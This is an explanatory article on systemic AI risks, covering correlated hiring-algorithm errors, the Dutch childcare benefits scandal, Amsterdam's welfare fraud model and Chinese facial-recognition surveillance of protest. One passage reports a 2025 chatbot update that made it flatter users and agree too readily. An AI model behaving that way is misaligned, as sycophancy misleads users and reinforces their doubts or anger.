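# Systemic risks of AI to society: human rights, the balance of power and shared reality

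## How a risk to society differs from a faulty product

A systemic risk of artificial intelligence (AI) is a risk that the technology damages institutions, or conditions that many people share, not only the users of one system. A product-level harm, such as a wrong answer from a chatbot or a biased credit score, is narrower and can be traced to one system and its users. In finance, "systemic risk" usually means the risk that linked failures cause a whole financial system to collapse. Writers on AI use the term more loosely for society-wide harm, and European Union law has its own definition, tied to the most capable models.

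The subject has become more important with the spread of general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and which companies build into many products. The same model may run a bank's help desk, a newspaper's research tool and a benefits office's correspondence, so a flaw in it can appear in all three at once.

Such risks threaten three things: fundamental rights, the balance of power and shared reality. Fundamental rights are a person's basic legal protections, such as privacy, equal treatment, fair procedure and free expression. Equal treatment suffers if every firm in town screens a 55-year-old bookkeeper's applications with the same software, and the bookkeeper never learns that it marks down older people. The balance of power is how far citizens, companies and branches of government can check one another. It shifts when a county moves its records and casework onto one company's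 AI and can no longer afford to leave, whatever the company charges or forbids. Shared reality means the facts and sources that enough people in a society accept for public argument to work. It suffers if everyone on a street asks a chatbot about a local ballot measure and gets a different answer, which the neighbours can't see or dispute. These examples are hypothetical.

### What sets a systemic risk apart

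The most visible difference is who gets hurt. An abusive chatbot reply hurts the person who reads it. In *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies*, Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) contrast such a reply with a million coherent, rule-abiding submissions that swamp a public agency. No single submission does any damage, but together they reduce the agency's capacity to listen, which harms everyone who had something to tell it. Such floods have happened without AI. After the 2020 US election, activists sent local offices so many public-records requests that Maricopa County in Arizona had to move staff from running elections to finding documents. The paper argues that AI will make such floods cheap and common, but this is a prediction. Agencies could use AI to sort the submissions, as the paper concedes, but sorting errors would then determine who gets a hearing.

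Systemic harm also tends to be the sum of many effects and is seldom a single incident. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk et al., 2024), a review of the academic literature, compares it to climate change in this respect. Small effects can build up over years, and some writers think people could lose their influence altogether this way. Effects can also happen at once, as in a correlated failure, where many decisions go wrong together because they rely on the same model, data or rule.

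This kind of harm can occur without any malfunction. In the example of the swamped agency, the software did what its users asked and wrote well. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues assume models that follow their users' intentions and share human values, and argue that the risk remains because it comes from the number of uses, not the conduct of any one model. If they are right, a developer can pass every test of good behaviour and still contribute to the harm.

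An ordinary faulty product is corrected from outside. Customers complain, reporters investigate, courts award damages, and voters may eventually change the law. A systemic risk can weaken these checks. The position paper describes government as a circuit in which citizens send in demands, officials process them, and the public sees the results and responds. Machine-written text can crowd out citizens' demands, and automated decisions can hide the reasoning behind them, so people have less information to base objections on. Fewer effective objections lead to fewer repairs, and the damage grows in a feedback loop, where a change strengthens its own cause. This reasoning comes from political theory and is much harder to test than a product's error rate.

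Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter on AI safety, note that responsibility for systemic harm is spread over so many actors that ordinary accountability no longer fits. Systemic harm is also hard to test for in advance. A carmaker can crash-test a car before selling it. A company that makes software for screening job applicants can measure its own errors before release, but it cannot know how many employers will buy the product or whether its errors will fall on the same people as its rivals' errors.

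### Ten employers and one error rate

Suppose a qualified person applies to ten employers, and each employer's screening tool wrongly rejects 10% of qualified people. If the tools err independently, the chance that all ten reject the person is 0.1 to the tenth power, or one in ten billion. If all ten employers use the same tool, and it gives the same result each time, the chance is one in ten.

There is a middle case, which is probably closer to life. Let the ten tools come from different makers, but let all of them misread one feature that 2% of qualified people have, say a long gap for illness. Otherwise they err independently, at a rate that keeps each tool's total at 10%. These figures are arithmetic, not data:

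| | Independent tools | Different tools, one shared flaw | One shared tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly rejected by a given employer | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Wrongly rejected by at least one of ten | 65% | 58% | 10% |
| Wrongly rejected by all ten | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 50 | 1 in 10 |

An inspector who tests any of these tools alone will find the same 10% rate of wrongful rejection. The total number of wrongful rejections is also the same, but they are spread differently. With independent tools, most people are wrongly rejected once or twice and find work elsewhere, while with a shared tool, most people are never wrongly rejected but a tenth are wrongly rejected every time. In the middle case, the flaw is hard to spot even by comparing the tools two at a time, because the correlation between any pair's errors is only about 0.18, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical.

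### Research on shared tools in hiring

When many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms, researchers call it an algorithmic monoculture, after the farming practice of planting a single crop that one disease can wipe out. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, used a mathematical model to show that a monoculture can do harm even without such a shock. A shared algorithm can be more accurate for each firm on its own than the alternatives, yet the firms together can still make worse choices. Bommasani (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, proposed that even tools that are not identical would turn away the same people if they shared components, such as training data or an underlying model. Tests on standard fairness datasets supported this for shared training data. Results for shared base models were mixed and depended on how developers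 had adapted the model.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) later provided evidence from real employers. It uses records from pymetrics, a company whose software scores job applicants on how they play a set of online games. The records cover 3.4 million applicants and 156 employers from 2018 to 2022. On average, the software did not recommend 42% of applications, and an employer with thousands of candidates for a post is unlikely to look at those again. Of the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions, 4%, or about twenty people, got no recommendations. That group is small, but the pattern does not depend on it. Of the 35,712 people who made four applications, 10% got no recommendations, whereas four independent decisions at the average rate would give about 3%. The paper's own comparison, which used the actual rejection rate of each position,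 also showed that more people were rejected from every position they applied to than would be expected by chance, however many applications they made.

Part of the cause is that the company stores an applicant's game results and reuses them for 330 days, so one poor performance can affect applications made months later. In 42 cases, different employers used the same model.

Bommasani and colleagues compared the pymetrics results with an earlier experiment in which economists had sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US firms. In that experiment, total rejection was about as common as it would be if the firms had decided independently. The comparison is only suggestive, because the experiment covered only entry-level jobs in one country and counted calls from employers instead of software scores. The pymetrics data also lack information on which applicants could have done the work,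 so some of the repeated rejections may have been correct. When the company ran 939 sampled applicants through 495 of its models, each applicant passed at least 52. But an applicant would have needed 25 applications to bring the risk of total rejection below one in a thousand, compared with ten if the models had erred independently.

The same records show that an acceptable average can hide unequal treatment. US regulators look more closely when one group's selection rate falls below four fifths of the most selected group's rate. The software passed that test for every racial group when all positions were pooled, but it failed for Black applicants in about one position in ten. New York City's law on hiring algorithms requires bias audits, but the city's worked example for auditors appears to pool data from several employers, which would make failures in individual positions harder to see.

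### Whether different models make the same mistakes

Buying from another company seems unlikely to spare an employer these problems if the product is a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models to multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. Models from the same company were more likely to make the same mistakes. So were more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

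The researchers then used 20 models to assess real CVs in a simulated job market where each firm interviewed its top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms decided independently, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview, but when each firm used a randomly chosen language model, around 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been poor candidates, and the simulation does not distinguish them from the rest.

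Later measurements mostly point the same way. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, a 2026 study of AI forecasting, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 typical of human forecasters. *Hidden Clones* (2026) finds that 17 models that interpret images provide about as much independent information as three independent models would. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2%, while a statistical model based on how often each pair of models failed together had predicted only 2.3%. Because 17 problems is a small number, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. Still, the gap resembles the middle column of the table above, where pairwise comparison understates the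 damage done by a flaw common to all the tools.

Studies differ on how similar leading models are. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports that one cluster of leading models deviated from the expected answers in nearly the same way across 62 tasks, with an average correlation of 0.90, while Claude and Gemini hardly resembled each other, at 0.12. The forecasting study had put Claude and Gemini at 0.74. The similarity of two models seems to depend heavily on what people ask of them, so a reassuring figure from one kind of work may not carry over to another.

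Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, looked for the stage of development at which the likeness arises. They tested ten open models from ten companies, both as base models, which have only learned to predict text, and after post-training, which teaches them to follow instructions. Each version chose between pairs of invented applicants in 76 occupations, and the researchers varied the names and graduation dates to signal race, sex and age. They counted an applicant as shut out if at least nine of the ten models would choose that person less than half the time. The share of applicants shut out rose from 5.6% with the base models to 17.3% after post-training.

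Most of that rise occurred because post-training made the models better at matching qualifications to the job, so they agreed more about which applicants were weak. But all ten post-trained models also favoured younger applicants, by between 1.2 and 12.7 percentage points, and post-training had increased the age penalty in eight of them. Applicants over 40 were shut out at a rate of 20.1%, against 14.5% for the rest. The profiles were short and synthetic, and the models were small enough to run on a single processor, so the percentages are weak evidence about any actual employer. The direction of the age effect is stronger evidence, because it recurred in models from ten companies in several countries.

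### The case against worrying about shared tools

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that the alarm over exclusion is misplaced. Manish Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 theory paper. Hedden and Raghavan's main point is that if there are 90 jobs and 100 candidates, ten people go without work whether the firms share one algorithm or use ninety. Even with a shared algorithm, rejection by one firm does not mean rejection by all, because once the first firm hires its favourite, the runner-up tops the list at the next. The ten-employers example looks alarming because it assumes a fixed pass mark and no limit on places. Shared tools may even help applicants in one respect. In the simulated market of Kim and colleagues, people who got offers under a single shared model got several at once and ended up at firms they liked better.

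The counting argument correctly rules out the claim that shared screening must by itself raise unemployment, but it doesn't settle who the ten people are. Hedden and Raghavan reply that a varied set of algorithms can also shut out a social group, and that which arrangement is worse depends on what one assumes about the algorithms' biases. They add that discrimination should be easier to find and remove when a single algorithm produces all the outcomes. The age results complicate both sides. Ten separately owned models leaned the same way, so a market with many suppliers could lose the ease of inspecting a single algorithm without gaining much variety.

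The more serious objection, according to the paper, concerns information. Several different algorithms, each as good as the shared one, together learn more about a pool of candidates than one does, and they are more likely to try an unfamiliar kind of candidate. One combined algorithm could in theory recover that advantage, but the paper expresses doubt that anyone could build it in practice.

### Accident, misuse and structure

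The idea that a technology can do harm without being faulty or misused is older than today's chatbots. For some years, most discussion of AI risk divided it into accidents, in which a system behaves in ways nobody intended, and misuse, in which people apply it to bad ends. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that both categories direct attention to the last step in a chain of causes, the engineer who made a mistake or the person who meant harm. They added a third category, structure, meaning the incentives and surroundings that push even competent and well-meaning people towards risky choices.

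Zwetsloot and Dafoe's historical example is the European railways before the First World War. On one reading, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, and so helped turn a crisis into a general war. The trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that historians still argue over how much the railways mattered.

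A second example runs in the other direction, from market pressure to a machine's failure. When an Uber self-driving car killed someone in early 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake. They feared that an over-sensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive.

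Under one proposed test, a risk has a structural cause if a change in one party's behaviour would make little difference to it. In the case of the ten employers with a shared tool, if just one switched to an independent tool with the same error rate, the applicant's chance of being rejected by all ten would fall from one in ten to one in a hundred. One employer could therefore greatly reduce the risk, but it has no reason to, because its own error rate would stay at 10% and the whole benefit would go to applicants it may never meet.

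The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses an altered form of this division. It sorts risks from general-purpose AI into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks, which come from widespread deployment across society and the economy. A review by Uuk and colleagues shows how much the last group now covers. From 1,781 documents, they selected 86 and identified 13 categories of systemic risk: control, democracy, discrimination, economy, environment, fundamental rights, governance, harms to non-humans, information, irreversible change, power, security and warfare. They also listed 50 sources of such risks, including algorithmic monoculture. Discrimination and fundamental rights fall under human rights, power and democracy under the balance of power, and information under shared reality. The list records what academics have written about. Uuk and colleagues took no position on how likely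 any of the risks are, worked from a rapid reading, and included many papers that had not passed peer review, so a category's inclusion is not evidence that the danger is real.

### Where the line blurs

One product with enough users can be a systemic risk by itself. Bommasani and colleagues report that by May 2023, more than 60 of the 100 largest US companies and eight of the ten largest federal agencies used hiring software from a single firm, HireVue. If that software broke down for a long time, it would be an ordinary product failure for which HireVue was clearly responsible, but it would also delay hiring at thousands of employers at once.

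A fault in a popular chatbot is also both a product fault and a risk to society. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily, in ways that could reinforce their doubts or anger. The fault was in one company's product, but it reached a very large number of people at once. OpenAI withdrew the update. Nobody can remove the preference for younger applicants by withdrawing one update, because it appears in ten models from ten different companies.

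## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, mainly in the 2010s, and made them repay sums that many could not afford. An algorithm helped the authority choose whom to investigate, so writers on AI often cite the case. The families' suffering is well documented, and the state has apologised and is paying compensation. People still disagree about how much of that suffering the algorithm caused.

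### How the benefit worked

The scheme began in 2005. The state pays part of the cost of registered day care for parents who work or study, up to 96% for families on low incomes and about a third for those on high incomes. It pays in advance and works out the exact entitlement afterwards, so a family can owe money without having done anything wrong.

From 2011 the government made enforcement harsher and more automatic because it was worried about people abusing the system. In 2013 the tax authority added a fraud-detection tool, the risk classification model. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) is the fullest account in English and draws on a 2020 investigation by the Dutch data protection regulator.

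The model checked each application against several dozen risk factors. Each factor that applied added points according to its weight, and the total was the application's risk score. The tax authority had built the model by comparing past applications that its staff had classed as correct or incorrect, so a new application scored higher the more it resembled the incorrect ones. The model also adjusted itself as new cases came in. The authority approved low-scoring applications automatically and sent the highest-scoring ones to an official, who did not learn why they had scored high.

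One of the model's factors was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no". As a hypothetical example, suppose officials have time to review the 1,000 highest-scoring files, and the last of these has 65 points. If foreign citizenship adds eight points, a foreign parent with 68 points is reviewed, while a Dutch parent with an otherwise identical file has 60 and is not. The government told Amnesty International that considering citizenship did not amount to using nationality as a risk factor. This is hard to accept, because the model scored Dutch and foreign parents differently, even though it did not distinguish between foreign nationalities such as Moroccan and Polish.

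Officials also selected people for investigation by nationality without using the model. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 Ghanaian nationals, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with Ghanaian nationality.

### What happened to a flagged family

When the model selected a family, the tax authority immediately suspended the family's benefit. An official then asked the parents for more proof that they were entitled to it. Parents who asked which document was missing or which figure was wrong often got no answer, so they had to defend themselves without knowing what they were accused of.

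The official could label the parents fraudsters for any error, however small. If a signature was missing from the day-care contract, or the parents had paid their own share of the fees late, the authority could reclaim everything it had paid and stop all future payments. The bill easily reached tens of thousands of euros.

Poor families owed the most because they had received the most. If a year of day care cost €15,000, a family reimbursed at 96% would have to return €14,400 over a missing signature, and a family on the lowest rate about €5,000.

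Under another rule, the authority recorded parents with the fraud label as having acted with "deliberate intent or gross negligence" if they had received more than €10,000 in a year or owed more than €3,000. It did not check whether this was true. Parents with that record could not repay in instalments. Both families in the example would have owed more than €3,000. Amnesty International describes families who fell into debt, lost their homes or broke up under the strain.

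*Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden*, a Blik op nieuws report on a court ruling in The Hague of 25 November 2026, describes a mother from whom the authority reclaimed large sums in 2007 and from 2011 to 2017. The authority took part of the money from her other benefits, for rent, health insurance and the children, so each demand left the family less able to meet the next. The court held the state liable to her children as well as to her, because the state should have foreseen the effect on them. It stressed that the case was exceptional and that the ruling does not cover every child of an affected parent.

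### The fall of the government and the state of compensation

In 2016 and 2017 four public advisory bodies warned that the design of the benefits system could quickly push people into serious debt. The scandal became public in 2018. In July 2020 parliament appointed a committee to investigate, which that December called the parents' treatment an unprecedented injustice. The whole cabinet resigned in January 2021. It also admitted that the tax authority had been more likely to investigate parents with a foreign or second nationality.

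By the end of 2025, 69,577 parents had applied for compensation and officials had recognised 43,753 of them as victims, according to the progress report *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2026). A recognised parent receives at least €30,000, and the average award is about €40,400. The formula compensates material damage at 25% of the sum the parent lost, and distress at €500 for every six months the trouble lasted.

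The number of victims is in dispute. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that the ministry had compensated at least 20,000 parents who were not victims. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) attributes the finding to seven closely involved sources and to internal emails and memos. If the report is right, fewer than 24,000 of the recognised parents were wronged. The ministry did not expressly deny the report, but said that nobody could reach a sound conclusion without reassessing every file, as quoted in Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026). It does not plan to reclaim the money. In addition, 14,805 parents failed a quick first check and then passed the full review. Either the first check missed many real victims or the full review was too generous,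 and the figures fit both explanations.

According to the government's written answers to parliament in March 2026 (Vaste commissie voor Financiën, *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden*, 2026), the whole operation had cost about €6.9 billion by the end of 2025, out of a budget of €11.3 billion. Parents whose losses exceed the basic award can claim for further damage. About 19,000 had done so, and the state had settled with 3,300. Judges had imposed 17,937 deadlines for decisions on the compensation office, which had missed 14,083 of them (79%).

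The government wants every parent entitled to extra compensation to have an offer by the end of 2027. In September 2026 the responsible minister told parliament that this was in doubt. The foundation at the centre of the work was completing about 300 claims a month but needed to complete at least 675, according to Nieuws.nl's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). In the same month parents learned that the state would not, for the time being, reassess the cases in which the authorities had taken children into care, although it had promised to do so, according to EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026).

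### Why most flagged claims can be honest

When fraud is rare, even a fairly accurate model can flag mostly honest people. Suppose 100,000 families claim a benefit and 1,000 of the claims are fraudulent. A model that catches 80% of the fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 5% of the others would flag 800 fraudulent claims and 4,950 honest ones. These figures are invented and are no guide to the accuracy of the Dutch model.

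| Hypothetical claims | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Honest | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
| Total | 5,750 | 94,250 | 100,000 |

Of the 5,750 flagged claims, 4,950 (86%) are honest. The base rate, which is the share of fraud among all claims, is so low that a small percentage of the honest claims outnumbers a large percentage of the fraudulent ones. Even if the model were tuned to wrongly flag only 2.5% of honest claims, 76% of the flagged claims would still be honest. For half of the flagged claims to be fraudulent, the model could wrongly flag no more than about 0.8% of honest claims.

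The model is still useful. A flagged claim is fraudulent 14% of the time, compared with 1% for a claim picked at random, so an office with few inspectors has good reason to check flagged claims first. But with the same model and the same accuracy, the harm to honest families depends on how the office responds to a flag. Suppose the benefit is worth €800 a month. If the office keeps paying and asks for the missing paper, 4,950 honest families have to answer a letter. If it suspends payment for three months while it checks, it withholds €2,400 from each of them, or nearly €12 million in all. If it treats a flag as proof and reclaims a year's benefit, each family owes €9,600 and together they owe about €47.5 million.

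Human review reduces the damage only if the reviewer is able to disagree with the score. An official who clears nine in ten of the honest families flagged still leaves 495 under suspicion. The Dutch officials saw a high score but not the reasons for it, and the tax authority had suspended payment before they opened the file.

### What the 2024 inquiry found

After the 2020 committee established what had happened, parliament set up another in February 2022 to find out how it could have happened. The new committee held 40 public hearings. The official English summary of its report, the House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024) ("Blind to people and the law"), blames all three branches of government.

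Parliament passed flawed laws, did not fix them, and limited people's access to justice. Its members, along with journalists, pushed for tougher action on fraud. The cabinet designed a system that held recipients responsible for the accuracy of complicated information and punished their mistakes as fraud. The agencies that carried out the policy broke the law.

Financial pressure made this worse. After years of budget cuts, agencies justified their fraud work with "business cases" that counted reclaimed benefits as proceeds, which gave them a reason to look for fraud even where there was none. Amnesty International reports the same pressure on the tax authority, which had to recover enough money from alleged fraudsters to pay for its detection methods, including the risk model.

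Perhaps the committee's most serious finding is that administrative judges knew how devastating the policy was and still did not protect the people who came before them. The case belongs among systemic risks because the judges, ministers and members of parliament who should have corrected the agency from outside all failed over the same years.

The committee found that agencies had violated the rights to privacy and equal treatment in their use of data. Their risk profiling made certain groups more likely to come under suspicion, and they passed unsubstantiated risk scores to one another. The committee also warned that the underlying patterns remained and that the scandal could happen again. Its recommendations included abolishing the benefits system.

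### Whether the algorithm was to blame

The algorithm was arguably a minor cause of the harm. The law and the tax authority's rules, not the model, turned a missing signature into a debt of tens of thousands of euros. In the case before the court in The Hague, the authority had begun reclaiming money six years before the model existed. Officials also discriminated without using the model when they searched their records for Ghanaians. Amnesty International itself calls the model "a small but important" part of the scandal.

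The law accounts for how badly families suffered, and the model accounts for some of the selection, including part of the discrimination. With the same law and the same need to recover money but no model, officials would have picked files by hand and ruined the families they picked. Under a milder law, a parent flagged by the model would have supplied a signature and kept the benefit. Working out how much of the selection was due to the model would require knowing how many of the victims it selected and how many officials picked by hand, and neither Amnesty's summary nor the inquiry's gives those figures.

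The most obvious thing automation added to the harsh law was scale. The model scored every application, so a badly chosen factor affected applicants across the country at once, which is a clear instance of correlated failure.

Automation also made decisions harder to explain. An official who acts on a score from a self-adjusting model may have no reason to give, whereas one who personally suspects a family can be made to state why. This partly explains why parents who asked what they had done wrong got no answer, but the authority also withheld information that it did have.

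Lastly, automation shifted the burden of proof. When the model selected a family, payment stopped and the parents had to prove they were entitled to it. The €3,000 rule went further, though it involved no learning or prediction. The authority wanted to process thousands of requests to repay in instalments more quickly, so it used the size of a debt to judge whether a parent had meant to cheat. Even a very crude rule can do this kind of harm if officials apply it automatically and nobody checks the result.

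### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

A carefully built algorithm might have prevented the trouble if a bad algorithm had been the main cause. Amsterdam tried to build a careful one for its general welfare payments. Rotterdam, by contrast, had never tested whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups too often, and France's benefits agency had never audited its model for bias.

The most detailed account of Amsterdam's system is *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, by Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists who spent eight months analysing it. *MIT Technology Review* published the story in June 2025 as *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI*. Amsterdam wanted to investigate fewer applicants, find a real problem in more of those it did investigate, and avoid bias. Its model used 15 factors, none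 of them nationality, ethnicity or sex, and the city chose a type of algorithm whose workings staff could inspect. The *Researchworthiness* entry in the government's public Algorithm Register lists assessments of the model's effect on privacy and human rights. The national tax authority had made no human rights assessment of its own model.

A flag did not lead to automatic rejection, but investigators could demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. The city first tried the model on past applications, where a flag had no consequences for anyone. Bias appeared even though the model had no information on nationality, presumably because some of the 15 factors were correlated with it. How bad it looked depended on the measure:

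| First version of the model | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, out of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model disadvantaged foreigners on the first three measures and the Dutch on the last. Amsterdam chose to equalise the second measure so that needless investigations would burden both groups equally.

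No model that makes mistakes could have equalised all four. The figures in the table imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants had something worth investigating, in the judgement of the city's staff, compared with 47% of the Dutch. Suppose the city had succeeded and wrongly flagged exactly 15% of each group. Those errors would have fallen on the 40% of non-Dutch applicants and the 53% of Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong. A blameless non-Dutch applicant would still have had a 37% chance of being flagged, compared with 28% for a blameless Dutch applicant. The city had to make a political choice about which of these inequalities mattered most. The 60% and 47% may themselves reflect prejudice, since they rest on investigators' opinions.

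To correct the bias, the city gave more weight in training to past cases where staff had found a Western applicant worth investigating or had cleared a non-Western applicant, and less weight to the other cases. In tests on past applications, this removed most of the gap between the two groups.

From June to August 2023 the city used the corrected model on all incoming applications. The model was now biased in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging Dutch applicants more often than foreigners, and women 22% more often than men. Investigations mostly increased, and investigators were barely more likely to find a real problem than under the old manual process. In late November 2023 Amsterdam announced it was shelving the project.

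Lighthouse Reports could explain part of this. Staff had found more than half of the cases in the training data worth investigating, whereas the manual process had flagged only about 7% of the welfare population. A model trained on such data will flag too many people, for the reason given in the base-rate example. The city could have fixed this by raising the score needed for a flag. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. The evidence is also limited. Because of privacy law, the city had to run the journalists' tests and send them the totals, and it could not fully reproduce its own earlier results.

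Amsterdam's failure weakens the case that better engineering would have prevented the national scandal. The city avoided most of the features critics had objected to in the tax authority's model, but still could not make its own model fair or useful. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, it also consulted a council of welfare recipients, who sharply criticised the project, but went ahead with the pilot anyway. Nothing like the national scandal followed, because the city measured the model's errors, limited the pilot to three months and stopped when the results were poor.

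### What more capable systems change

Both models were simple by present standards. One added up points for several dozen factors and the other weighed 15. Neither could interpret a day-care contract or a parent's letter. Today's large language models can read the whole file, question the applicant and draft the decision. For now, any prediction of how this will affect welfare is extrapolated from the two Dutch cases, and the effect could be good or bad.

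Investigators' time has always limited how many people a benefits office can pursue. Software that investigates can examine everyone closely every month, so any error rate applies to far more decisions. Bias also becomes harder to locate. Amsterdam could list the 15 factors its system used and debate each one, but a model that reads letters and bank statements can infer a person's origin from a name, a turn of phrase or a transfer abroad, and officials can't prevent this by deleting a single field.

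These systems can also give a written reason for each decision, which the Dutch parents badly needed. But a language model can write a plausible reason that had no effect on its decision, so a parent might disprove the stated reason and still get the same decision.

A more accurate model would wrongly flag fewer families, but it could make matters worse for those it still flagged. If a new model caught 95% of the fraud in the earlier example of 100,000 claims and wrongly flagged only 0.5% of the honest claims, it would flag 950 fraudulent claims and 495 honest ones. Officials would learn from experience that about two-thirds of flagged claims were fraudulent, and they would have less patience with a parent who insisted that a flag was wrong.

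The same abilities could prevent the original error. Software that reads the contract when a parent applies can detect the missing signature and request it before the state pays anything. Amsterdam or The Hague could buy such a tool, and the government would still decide whether to use it to help applicants or to catch them.

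## Facial recognition and protest in China

Police forces in China appear to buy facial recognition partly to prevent protest. The loss of freedom is therefore partly intended, whereas the Dutch tax authority did not mean to ruin families when it looked for fraud. The main evidence is *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), an economics study of police purchases and local unrest in the 2010s. It estimates that unrest leads police to buy more of the technology, which then dampens later unrest, and that the contracts make the firms that supply it more innovative. These are statistical estimates from historical records, because nobody could run such an experiment.

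### Why AI changes surveillance

Recording people was cheap long before AI, but paying people to review the results was expensive. Cameras run all day, and phones, payment systems and websites log their users automatically. In 2019, Shanghai's Pudong district shared more than 8,000 video channels with the police, according to *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank. If one officer can watch 16 channels at once, watching all 8,000 would take 500 officers at any moment, or about 2,100 in total to cover nights and weekends. Without them, the police can only go back to the footage once they know that something has happened.

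Facial recognition software identifies people automatically. It turns each face into a list of numbers, compares that list with those made from stored photographs, and reports a match if two are close enough. Once the police have a name, they can connect the sighting to the person's other records. In 2020 a Chinese police newspaper reported that a system in Hangzhou had recognised a fugitive on the street and that officers made the arrest within 17 minutes.

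Facial recognition can identify people, but it does not show what they are saying or planning. People still had to read the messages and work out what a crowd was doing. Language models can now do some of that work too, so the limit becomes the number of officers available to make arrests and check the software's mistakes.

Two results in *AI-tocracy* fit the idea that facial recognition does work that would otherwise require people. Police forces that bought it hired fewer officers a year later, and more of the new recruits had desk jobs. High-resolution cameras without facial recognition did not reduce unrest, which is what one would expect if police had too few people to interpret the images. A state that needs fewer people to carry out surveillance also depends less on its citizens' cooperation.

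### What the researchers measured

Beraja and colleagues measured unrest using a database of events that software had extracted from news reports. It contained 9,267 incidents in China from 2014 to 2020. Only about a quarter were protests. The rest were public demands, such as calls for policy changes, and threats, such as threatened boycotts.

To measure purchases, the researchers searched nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and matched them with a list of 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition firms. They found 28,023 contracts with police and other security agencies. In one, a police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system to cover at least 30 million people. The researchers then compared incidents and contracts in each prefecture, an administrative area below the province, quarter by quarter.

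Simply comparing places could mislead about both whether unrest leads police to buy facial recognition and whether the technology reduces unrest. A local economic boom might cause unrest and also give the police more money to spend. And because police buy the technology where unrest is common, places that use it heavily could have more unrest than places without it, even if it reduces unrest.

The researchers got round this by using the weather, which affects whether people gather but is outside police control. On a day when people are protesting somewhere in China, a thunderstorm may keep people at home in one city while crowds form in another. The researchers took 18 weather measurements and used an algorithm to pick the combinations that best predicted local unrest, taking into account whether there was unrest elsewhere that day. They then checked whether purchases rose after the unrest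 that the weather predicted. To study the opposite effect, they tested whether weather that encourages unrest led to less of it where the police already had more facial recognition.

### The size of the effects

The study found that when unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, or about 18 incidents, police signed roughly 0.7 more facial recognition contracts in the next quarter, an increase of about 0.2 standard deviations. The average prefecture signed 1.7 such contracts a quarter. The weather-based estimate was higher, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. Purchases rose only slightly before the unrest and much more in the quarter after it, which suggests that the police were reacting to events.

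In the other direction, the effect of weather that favors unrest was about a quarter smaller in prefectures with one standard deviation more facial recognition. It was more than half smaller where police had also bought many cameras.

It would be easy to read this as a quarter less unrest, but the study found something more modest. Invented figures make the difference clear:

| Hypothetical incidents per quarter | Average weather | Weather that encourages unrest | Increase |
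|---|---|---|---|
| Average facial recognition | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| One standard deviation more | 10 | 17.5 | 7.5 |

The increase falls by 25%, but the total in the bad quarter falls by only 12.5%, and nothing changes in average weather. The actual estimates look similar. In average weather, prefectures with more facial recognition had almost the same amount of unrest as the others.

The researchers also checked purchases by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools. Their estimated effect was about a fifth as large and could easily have been zero, so local officials' general enthusiasm for new technology probably does not explain the result.

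### How political control could feed innovation

Economists have often expected autocracies to be bad at innovation, because inventors fear that the state will take what they build. Facial recognition may be an exception. In the two years after winning a first police contract in a prefecture with recent unrest, a firm released about ten more software products, an increase of 49%. Around five of these were for commercial customers. The contracts bring in money and probably data, since a firm that trains its software on police images can reuse what it learns in a product for shops.

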